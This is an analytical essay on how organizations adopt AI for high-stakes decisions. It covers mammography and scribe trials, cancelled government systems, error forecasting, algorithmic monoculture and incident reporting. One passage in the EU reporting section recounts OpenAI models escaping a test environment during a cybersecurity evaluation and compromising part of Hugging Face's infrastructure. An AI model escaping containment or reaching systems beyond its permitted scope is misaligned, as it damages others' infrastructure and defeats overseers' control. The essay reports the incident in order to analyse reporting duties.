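Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). In groups of about 53,000 women, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce, although headlines reported it as a 12% cut. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, and it did.

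Other results favored AI more clearly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers. According to epocrates, it also found a significantly larger share of all cancers than standard reading, which found 73.8%, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The AI group also had 21% fewer large interval cancers, which is closer to what patients care about than the number of cancers found, since some cancers would never have caused harm.

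A radiologist looked at every scan, so a wrong score could not clear a woman by itself. The researchers also checked safety partway through. They followed women for two years after a clear result and so learned of the cancers that screening had missed.

The motive for the trial was less clear-cut than its design. There was a real shortage of radiologists, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives it as a reason to adopt the method. But the researchers set out to evaluate AI, and they compared it with the existing routine, not with other ways to save radiologists' time. The trial still counts as problem-first for most purposes, because they fixed the measure of success before they saw the results.

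A screening program elsewhere that now buys the same software because Sweden did would be copying to learn, with far better evidence than most copiers have. The sepsis results are still a reason for it to test the software locally.

### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor then edits. The scribe doesn't make decisions, but other clinicians may later rely on the note. Doctors' complaints about paperwork were old and well documented, but hospitals adopted scribes quickly and widely before anyone had published a randomized trial of them.

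*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports one of the first, at UCLA Health in Los Angeles, where 238 physicians in 14 specialties used Microsoft's DAX, a rival called Nabla, or neither. Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual practice, and DAX made no significant difference, according to a summary of *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*. 24x7 gives the change in seconds. Nabla users spent 41 seconds less on each note than before, compared with 18 seconds less among doctors without a scribe. For a doctor who writes 20 notes a day, the difference comes to

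20 × (41 − 18) = 460 seconds

or under eight minutes.

AI scribes may have improved doctors' well-being more than their schedules. According to Consultant360's summary of a second randomized trial, by Afshar and colleagues, scribes reduced exhaustion among health practitioners but did not significantly increase their professional fulfillment. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a larger study in which scribe users saved a modest amount of time and saw half a patient more per week. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, said the time saved was unlikely to explain the fall in burnout reported in earlier studies. Perhaps doctors find editing a note less tiring than writing one, or can look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

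UCLA was unusual because it tested scribes before choosing one. According to the trial registration republished on the site Syfrah, the health system already expected to roll out a scribe in spring 2025 and used the trial to compare the candidates. If it had bought DAX without a trial, it might have paid for a tool that saved its doctors no measurable time.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* notes that the trial was short and covered one academic center. There is no comparable evidence on simpler remedies, such as shorter notes or human assistants. Inaccurate notes also remain a concern, although the doctor was in the room and can usually spot a mistake. Adopting a scribe before the evidence is in is therefore less risky than adopting a sepsis model that early, because nobody in the room can see the cases a sepsis model misses.

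The reasons so many hospitals adopted AI scribes are hard to determine. Doctors wanted relief from writing notes, vendors were selling scribes, and other hospitals were buying them. Early users could also judge the drafts for themselves, so they may have had decent private evidence that nobody published. We can't tell whether hospitals copied one another or learned from such evidence without knowing what each had tried before it signed a contract.

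### Motive set against fit

The table sorts the cases by what came first and how well the tool did its stated task where people used it. A question mark means the motive is uncertain.

| | Good or fair fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| A stated problem came first | MASAI screening; Epic's model at MetroHealth | MiDAS |
| The technology or imitation came first | AI scribes (?) | VA contract tool (?); Epic's original model at many hospitals (?) |

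All the question marks are in the bottom row. Only MASAI and MiDAS have records good enough to classify both motive and fit with some confidence. Both started from a problem but differed in fit, which is enough to establish that motive does not determine fit. The evidence that starting from the technology leads to poor fit is weaker, because the motive in each case that appears to have started that way is partly a guess.

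The Epic model appears twice because fit depends on where a system is used as well as on the system itself. The second version would be hard to place in the table because it sorts patients better than the first, but most of its alerts are false and no published trial shows that it saves lives. MetroHealth's place in the table depends on one trial, which tested a model combined with a pharmacist.

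Good fit is more closely associated with a local test before general use than with motive. MetroHealth, the Swedish researchers and UCLA all ran such a test, while Redden and colleagues found none for MiDAS, and the VA's engineer had one day. This pattern is suggestive but partly built in, because only a local test can show fit, so an untested system can't appear in the left-hand column however well it works. Organizations that run trials may also be better at other things.

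The table can't show how often problem-first adoption fails. One of its three problem-first entries failed, but all five systems became well known because something unusual happened to them, whether a scandal, a lawsuit or a very large trial. Estimating the failure rate would require a list of systems drawn up before anyone knew how they had turned out.

### Sixty-one canceled systems

Redden and colleagues came closer to a systematic list by collecting government systems that agencies had paused, canceled or banned. They asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news and official documents, mostly in 2020. They then studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people. They found 61 systems, 33 of them in North America, and do not claim the list is complete.

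Eighteen of the 61 cancellations were bans or moratoriums that the researchers coded as coming before any use, many of them on facial recognition. Of the other 43, agencies stopped three during development, nine after a pilot and 31, or about 72%, after the system was in use and had begun to affect people. Early rejections rarely become public, so their true share must be higher than the list suggests, which weakens the evidence that safeguards work late.

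The researchers recorded every reason that contributed to a decision, so one system can appear under several.

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical press investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
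| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew it | 3 |

The reasons total 147, or about 2.4 per system. Doubts about effectiveness are the most common reason and the closest to poor fit, but half of the systems were cancelled without any such doubt on record. A city that bans facial recognition because it objects to police surveillance may be rejecting a tool that works as intended, so cancellation is a poor measure of failure.

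Outsiders played a large part in stopping systems that were already running. Of the 31 systems that agencies stopped after implementation, 17 had drawn investigative or critical press coverage, and 18 ended as a result of official review or a legal challenge. Both happened in Michigan and in Australia, where an automated system for recovering supposed welfare debts, known as robodebt, ran for nearly four years. The people affected often had to prove that the accusation was false, and few had the money or time to do so until lawyers organized them.

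Redden and colleagues write that agencies seemed to want to improve efficiency, lower costs and experiment with the technology, but did not record which of these motives came first for each system. Someone could check the 12 detailed cases for a problem statement dated before the contract, but those cases cover only systems that had already been stopped.

Health care is nearly absent too, with one system on the list, compared with 32 in policing and law and 12 in welfare and benefits. Hospitals probably drop tools as often as police forces do, but a hospital can turn off an alert without a court order or a vote, as Michigan's did in 2020. The study also counts MiDAS as cancelled, although the state kept the software and gave the fraud decisions back to its staff.

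The German state of Baden-Württemberg ran a trial of PRECOBS, a program that predicts where burglaries will happen, and brought in independent reviewers. It decided not to adopt the program, partly because of their review.

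## Forecasting where high-stakes failures will appear

The five case studies cover systems with public results. A forecast of where AI will do harm in high-stakes decisions also has to cover systems that nobody has examined. The number of publicly known failures depends on how often AI goes wrong, how many decisions it affects, whether anyone catches the mistakes, and whether anyone reports the ones that get through.

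### From wrong decisions to reported failures

These factors multiply:

reported failures = decisions made with AI × error rate × share of errors not caught × share reported

Without the share of errors reported, the formula gives the number of harmful errors, but it treats them all as equally bad, so severity needs a separate weight. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about raw incident counts, which combine how readily people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm.

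In hypothetical sector A, banks use AI to block suspicious card payments, and customers call at once when their cards fail. In sector B, also hypothetical, public agencies use AI to assess disability claims, and people whose claims are denied often don't know that software was involved.

| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made with AI | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 2%, or 20,000 | 10%, or 5,000 |
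| Errors not caught | 10%, or 2,000 | 60%, or 3,000 |
| Harmful errors reported | 20%, or 400 | 5%, or 150 |

Anyone counting reports would send inspectors to sector A, although sector B has 1,000 more harmful errors from a twentieth of the decisions.

Dividing reports by decisions gives 0.04% for sector A and 0.3% for sector B. Sector B correctly looks worse, but by a factor of 7.5 instead of the true 30. If people in sector B reported only one harmful error in 200, however, there would be 15 reports, or 0.03% of decisions, and sector A would again wrongly look more dangerous.

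### Where the motive for adoption comes in

Pressure to adopt AI probably increases the number of decisions made with it. In the European survey experiment, firms planned to spend more on AI after hearing how many of their peers had invested. But a forecast based on the number of decisions already includes this effect. Adding a measure of pressure improves the forecast only if the measure also predicts the error rate or the share of errors that nobody catches.

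There is reason to expect more errors, and a larger share of them uncaught, when an organization adopts AI to keep up with rivals. A tool that wasn't chosen to solve a specific problem is more likely to fit its cases badly, and a buyer who mainly wanted to have the tool has less reason to look for its mistakes. These effects multiply. Suppose a bank that bought its software for this reason has an error rate of 3% instead of 2%, and misses 30% of errors instead of 10%. Harmful, uncaught errors then rise from 0.2% to 0.9% of decisions, a 4.5-fold increase.

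That argument is about mechanism, and the cases only partly support it. Michigan's unemployment agency started from a measured problem but still had a very high error rate and almost no working checks.

Pressure to adopt AI may also reduce the share of failures that become public, since an organization that adopted AI to look modern has little reason to search for embarrassing results. Pressure could then increase harm in a sector while reported failures fall.

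### Warning signs

The theories of adoption imply several things that an outsider could observe before a system fails.

| Warning sign | Theory behind it | Why harmful errors should increase | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated measure of success | Garbage can model | Staff can't tell a wrong output from a right one | Business case, tender documents |
| The tool came with other software | Garbage can model | Nobody compared it with alternatives | Contracts, release notes |
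| Adoption outruns local testing | Information cascades | Buyers rely on each other's choices | Customer lists, published tests |
| Outcomes arrive late or never | Mimetic pressure | Uncertainty invites copying, and errors stay hidden | The nature of the decision |
| Affected people can hardly appeal | Decoupling | An empty safeguard costs the organization no support | Appeal deadlines, reversal rates |

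Late outcomes and weak appeals depend mostly on the type of decision. Every hospital that uses a triage model learns slowly what happened to patients who gave up and went home. Late outcomes can therefore help compare the risk of triage with that of invoice processing, but they can't identify the riskiest hospital. Adopters do differ in whether they have a measure of success, so the lack of one can help tell them apart.

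Bundling is probably the weakest of the five. In the American hospital survey, customers of the leading electronic health record vendor were more likely than other hospitals to report local tests, perhaps because a large vendor makes testing easier. Bundling is more worrying when there is no sign of a local test.

If buyers publish their tests, it is easy to measure how many use a model without having tested it. Suppose 200 hospitals use a model and ten have tested it on their own patients. The other 190 may have followed those ten, which is reasonable if their patients are similar, or they may have adopted it because other hospitals that hadn't tested it did.

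A warning sign is useful only if sound deployments mostly lack it. Suppose that 10% of systems fail badly, and that 90% of the failing systems and 70% of the others have vague goals. Finding vague goals then raises the chance of failure from 10% to only 12.5%. A sign present in 60% of the failing systems and 15% of the others would raise it to 31%. Judging by what executives admit in surveys, some signs of pressure are very common, so a combination of signs may be more informative than any single sign.

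### Why failures could come together

Copying may affect when failures happen as well as how many there are. Suppose ten hospitals use ten different triage models, each with a 5% chance of a serious failure in any year. There is a 40% chance that at least one hospital has a failure in a given year, and practically no chance that all ten do. If the hospitals copy each other and buy the same model, and the fault lies in the model, no hospital has a failure in 95% of years and all ten do in the other 5%. The average is half a failure per year in both cases.

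A record without failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety when everyone uses the same product. If the ten hospitals used different models, they would go three years without a failure by luck 21% of the time, compared with 86% if they shared one model.

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formally modeled this concern in 2021 under the name algorithmic monoculture. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker, yet society may do worse than with noisier judges who err independently. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues extended the idea to foundation models. They studied outcome homogenization, the extent to which different systems reject the same people, and expected it to be greater among systems built from shared components.

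Buying models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

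Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random,

share of applicants with no interview = 0.75^20 ≈ 0.3%

When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere.

That 20% doesn't measure error. All the firms in the simulation had the same job description, so 20 perfect recruiters would have picked the same quarter of applicants and left 75% without an interview. The people harmed are suitable applicants whom every firm rejects for the same bad reason, and a count of rejections doesn't distinguish them from the other rejected applicants.

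*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion. It also finds that arguments about people's control over their own prospects support both sides, since a single algorithm may make it harder for rejected applicants to find another route but easier for people to learn how to game the system. Peng and Garg argue that applicants can even gain on average, because firms hire about as many people as before and applicants with several offers can choose between them.

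Organizations can also become more alike after they buy AI tools. Endacott and Leonardi, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, point out that many of these tools learn from all their customers' pooled data and so recommend what suits the average customer. A hospital with unusual patients, which such a tool would fit worst, could end up with the average hospital's practices without deciding to copy anyone.

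Similar outputs don't always mean similar mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied code from Kaggle, a site that runs data science contests, and found that AI assistants seem to standardize the style of code while leaving the general approach to a problem diverse. Solutions that look different can also rest on the same idea. To know whether two hospitals are likely to fail together, one has to compare their errors on the same patients, not just their vendors.

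*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which institutions that use the same model have perfectly correlated errors. Real institutions feed the model different cases. Epic's updated sepsis model needed quite different alert thresholds at Michigan and Emory to catch the same share of patients, so a threshold that fails in one hospital may work in the other. One good test can also expose a shared fault everywhere, and one update can fix it.

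Organizations may fail in similar ways even if each chose the best product independently, because the best products tend to make the same mistakes. A cluster of failures therefore would not show that the organizations had copied each other.

### What the incident databases count

People usually look for records of AI failures in three public sources. The AI Incident Database, maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harms and near-harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), both get their incidents from news articles. The third source, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between those two is not independent confirmation.

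According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the MIT tracker counted 5,499 reports in the AI Incident Database in March 2026, covering 1,366 separate incidents. Under a coding scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the most affected sectors include policing, government, transport, retail, health and social care, and the information and communication industry. This list plausibly reflects where AI does harm, but it could also reflect where AI is common and which subjects journalists like to cover.

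News coverage favors some failures over others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warns that incident databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly concludes that acute, alarming events with a legal case attached are likely to be recorded, while slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce an event to report. A single product can also generate many entries that may all reflect one fault.

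An entry in the AI Incident Database can cover one person or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged users' thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six described individual people, three reported safety tests and three were composite accounts, one of them based on figures from OpenAI about its users. Counting the harms described instead of the entries gave 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of that increase comes from a few sources describing many users at once, so it doesn't show a 5,000-fold rise in harm.

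Failures may be reported least often in the situations that the warning signs identify. A person who loses a benefit and can't appeal is less likely to discover the error or to have a lawyer who calls a newspaper. If many reported failures count as support for the argument about adoption pressure, and few reported failures count as a sign of underreporting, no number of reports could count against it. Testing the argument therefore requires measuring errors directly, by checking samples of decisions.

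### Mandatory reporting in Europe

A legal duty to report would reduce the dependence on journalists. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Some guides still give August 2, 2026 as its starting date, but a European Union regulation of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules on which the duty depends. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reporting now starts on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the act lists, such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission has published guidance and a reporting template, which the bank still describes as drafts.

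Many existing systems will stay outside the rules even after those dates, because the July regulation exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of those systems. A vendor that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in Europe in 2026 and leaves the design alone can sell the same tool to new customers in 2029 without reporting what goes wrong. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. Vendors update AI products often, so how many systems stay exempt depends on which updates regulators treat as significant.

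A separate reporting duty already covers the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These inquiries concern events in laboratories, so they reveal little about failures in hospitals or benefits offices.

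Researchers may not see many of the incident reports. Under the amended EU AI Act, the AI Office will receive reports about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and national authorities will receive most others. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports, and that the act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few frontier developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports.

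### The simpler forecast: scale and stakes

The main alternative to forecasting failures from adoption pressure is to forecast them from exposure and stakes alone, which for US federal agencies points to Veterans Affairs. This method needs only a count of decisions and a rough estimate of their importance.

In the invented example this forecast does badly. Sector A has 20 times as many decisions, so it should have 20 times as many harmful errors, but sector B has more:

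harm in B / harm in A = (1/20) × (10% / 2%) × (60% / 10%) = 1.5

In this invented example, the differences in error rate and in uncaught errors together come to a factor of 30, which outweighs the factor of 20 in scale. Real differences in scale can be much larger. A national payment network may make 10,000 times as many decisions as a county benefits office, and no plausible difference in error rates would offset that. Across sectors, the number of decisions should therefore usually predict total harm better than anything about motive.

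Adoption pressure could be more useful for comparing organizations that do the same job on a similar scale. A forecast based on exposure and stakes ranks two hospitals equally if both use triage software and have 40,000 emergency visits each. If one has five times as many uncaught errors, something other than exposure and stakes must explain the difference, possibly adoption pressure. An inspector with a budget for 20 inspections usually has to choose between similar hospitals like these, rather than between hospitals and banks.

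The incident databases don't provide enough evidence to choose between the two forecasts. They don't record how many decisions were made, so nobody can tell whether law enforcement appears often because police use AI a lot, use it badly, or attract reporters. The most affected sectors also vary between lists. Health is among the most affected in the AI Incident Database, but it accounts for only one of the 61 canceled government systems that Redden and colleagues collected, partly because they looked only at government.

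### Better models, more decisions

Both forecasts have to allow for models that improve quickly. Suppose that a new model cuts the error rate in sector B from 10% to 2%. The agencies are impressed and use it for 400,000 decisions instead of 50,000. Caseworkers rarely see it make a mistake, so they check less, and the share of errors not caught rises from 60% to 90%. Then

harmful errors = 400,000 × 2% × 90% = 7,200

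compared with 3,000 before. Harm per decision has fallen from 6% to 1.8%, yet more than twice as many people have suffered an AI error. Mengesha and colleagues would label this trend "mitigating", because exposure is growing while harm per use is falling.

The rise in AI failures from 3,000 to 7,200 may also mean fewer harmful errors overall, because caseworkers used to make the other 350,000 decisions and they made mistakes too. If 4% of their decisions were harmfully wrong, they made 14,000 such errors on top of the AI's 3,000, and the new model has cut the total from 17,000 to 7,200. If only 1% were harmfully wrong, the total has risen from 6,500 to 7,200. The total is unchanged if the caseworkers' rate was 1.2%. An agency can't tell from a count of AI failures whether the total rose or fell unless it also measured its own staff's errors.

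There is some evidence that harm per use is falling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) found that an index of AI incidents had declined relative to an index of AI use. But reporters may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine, which would produce the same decline. The paper describes underreporting as the dominant bias in the AI Incident Database.

Better models may also make failures rarer but more likely to coincide, if the link Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and shared errors holds for models newer than those they tested.

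Model improvement weakens one part of the argument about motive. A hospital that bought a mediocre tool because its rivals had one may get a good tool a year later through an ordinary update. The update can also change how the model behaves on the hospital's patients, and only a hospital that keeps testing would notice. As models improve, the gap in error rates between careful and careless adopters may shrink, so that they differ mainly in the share of errors they catch.

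### A simulated market with insurance

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an early model of both AI adoption and failure. It simulated 300 firms in 11 industries over 300 days. A small language model decided for each firm whether to buy AI, which of four vendors to buy it from and, in half of the simulations, whether to insure against losses from it. In another part of the simulation, an AI agent carried out office tasks such as cleaning up files and drafting emails in a sealed-off workspace, and its actual mistakes determined the firms' losses.

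The simulated firms behaved roughly as the theories of copying suggest. They rated AI more highly when more of the firms they could observe had adopted it. When they renewed a contract, they stayed with the same vendor about 95% of the time. This is weak evidence about real firms, because the designers made the simulated firms sensitive to their peers. The 1972 garbage can simulation had a similar problem with herding.

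With insurance available, 84.4% of firms were using AI at the end of the run, compared with 75.0% without it, and an average of 1.33 firms went bankrupt, compared with 4.33. Insured firms started using AI much earlier, so the adoption gap averaged about 28 points over the whole run, and the effect on exposure was larger than the 9-point gap at the end suggests.

Yuan and colleagues present this as a benefit, and it is one for the firms that use AI, which bear the losses in the simulation. In the formula, insurance increased the number of uses but did not change the error rate. The simulated tasks involve no decisions about patients or claimants. If the firms had been hospitals, patients would have faced more AI errors while the hospitals were better protected from the cost.

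The simulation also held moral hazard constant, so insured firms did not become more careless. Real firms might check less once someone else pays for mistakes. Insurers could also make firms more careful, for example by refusing to cover a triage model that a hospital had never tested on its own patients. The simulation can't show which effect would be larger.

The simulation compares markets with and without insurance, but not firms that copy their peers with firms that don't. The second comparison would be fairly easy to run, since the simulated firms already differ in how much their peers influence them. Researchers could vary that influence, keep everything else the same, and see whether the firms that copied most lost more money per task. They couldn't draw conclusions about hospitals from the result, but it would help them plan a test on real organizations.

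### A test registered in advance

To test whether adoption pressure improves forecasts, researchers would have to commit to their predictions before the results exist. They could publish the design and scoring rules first, as economists did for the German firm experiment, and then select, say, 400 AI systems about to go live in hospitals, benefits agencies and large employers. Systems that organizations later cancel would have to stay in the sample, or it would lose the worst ones.

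The baseline forecast would be the number of decisions per year multiplied by an agreed severity score. The pressure score would come from the five warning signs, which two raters would assess separately. They would read only documents written before the system went live and before the study was announced, because organizations that know about the scoring will write better business cases.

After a year, specialists could measure the outcome by taking a random sample of 300 decisions from each system, including those about rejected applicants and patients in the slow queue, and deciding each case again from the original file without seeing the AI's output. News reports would be a poor measure. Mengesha and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For the benefits agencies, the question might be how many claimants per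 year wrongly lost a payment after an AI system had assessed their claim.

A sample of 300 decisions would be enough in a sector like B, where about 18 would be harmful errors. In a sector like A, the same sample would contain an expected 0.6 harmful errors, and finding ten would take 5,000 decisions. The test is practical mainly where errors are common or specialists can review a case quickly.

The baseline already includes the number of decisions, so the pressure score can improve on it only by predicting the rate of uncaught errors. Suppose researchers call a system a failure if that rate exceeds a limit set beforehand, and half of the 400 systems have high pressure scores. If 14% of those fail and 6% of the others do, the difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce. If the figures are 12% and 8%, the difference is only 1.3 times its standard error,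 and the study would probably miss it. A null result from 400 systems would rule out a large effect of pressure but not a modest one.

Recruitment would be difficult, because the organizations whose safeguards exist mainly on paper have the most reason to refuse. Public agencies are the best place to start, since a legislature or funder can make participation a condition of funding.

The researchers should also register a second rival forecast based only on whether the organization finished a local test before going live. In the five case studies, good fit was more closely associated with local testing than with motive. Pressure may matter mostly because it leads organizations to skip the test, and inspectors can verify a test far more easily than a motive. If the pressure score predicts no better than the testing forecast, inspectors could ask for the test results and ignore why the organization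 bought the system.
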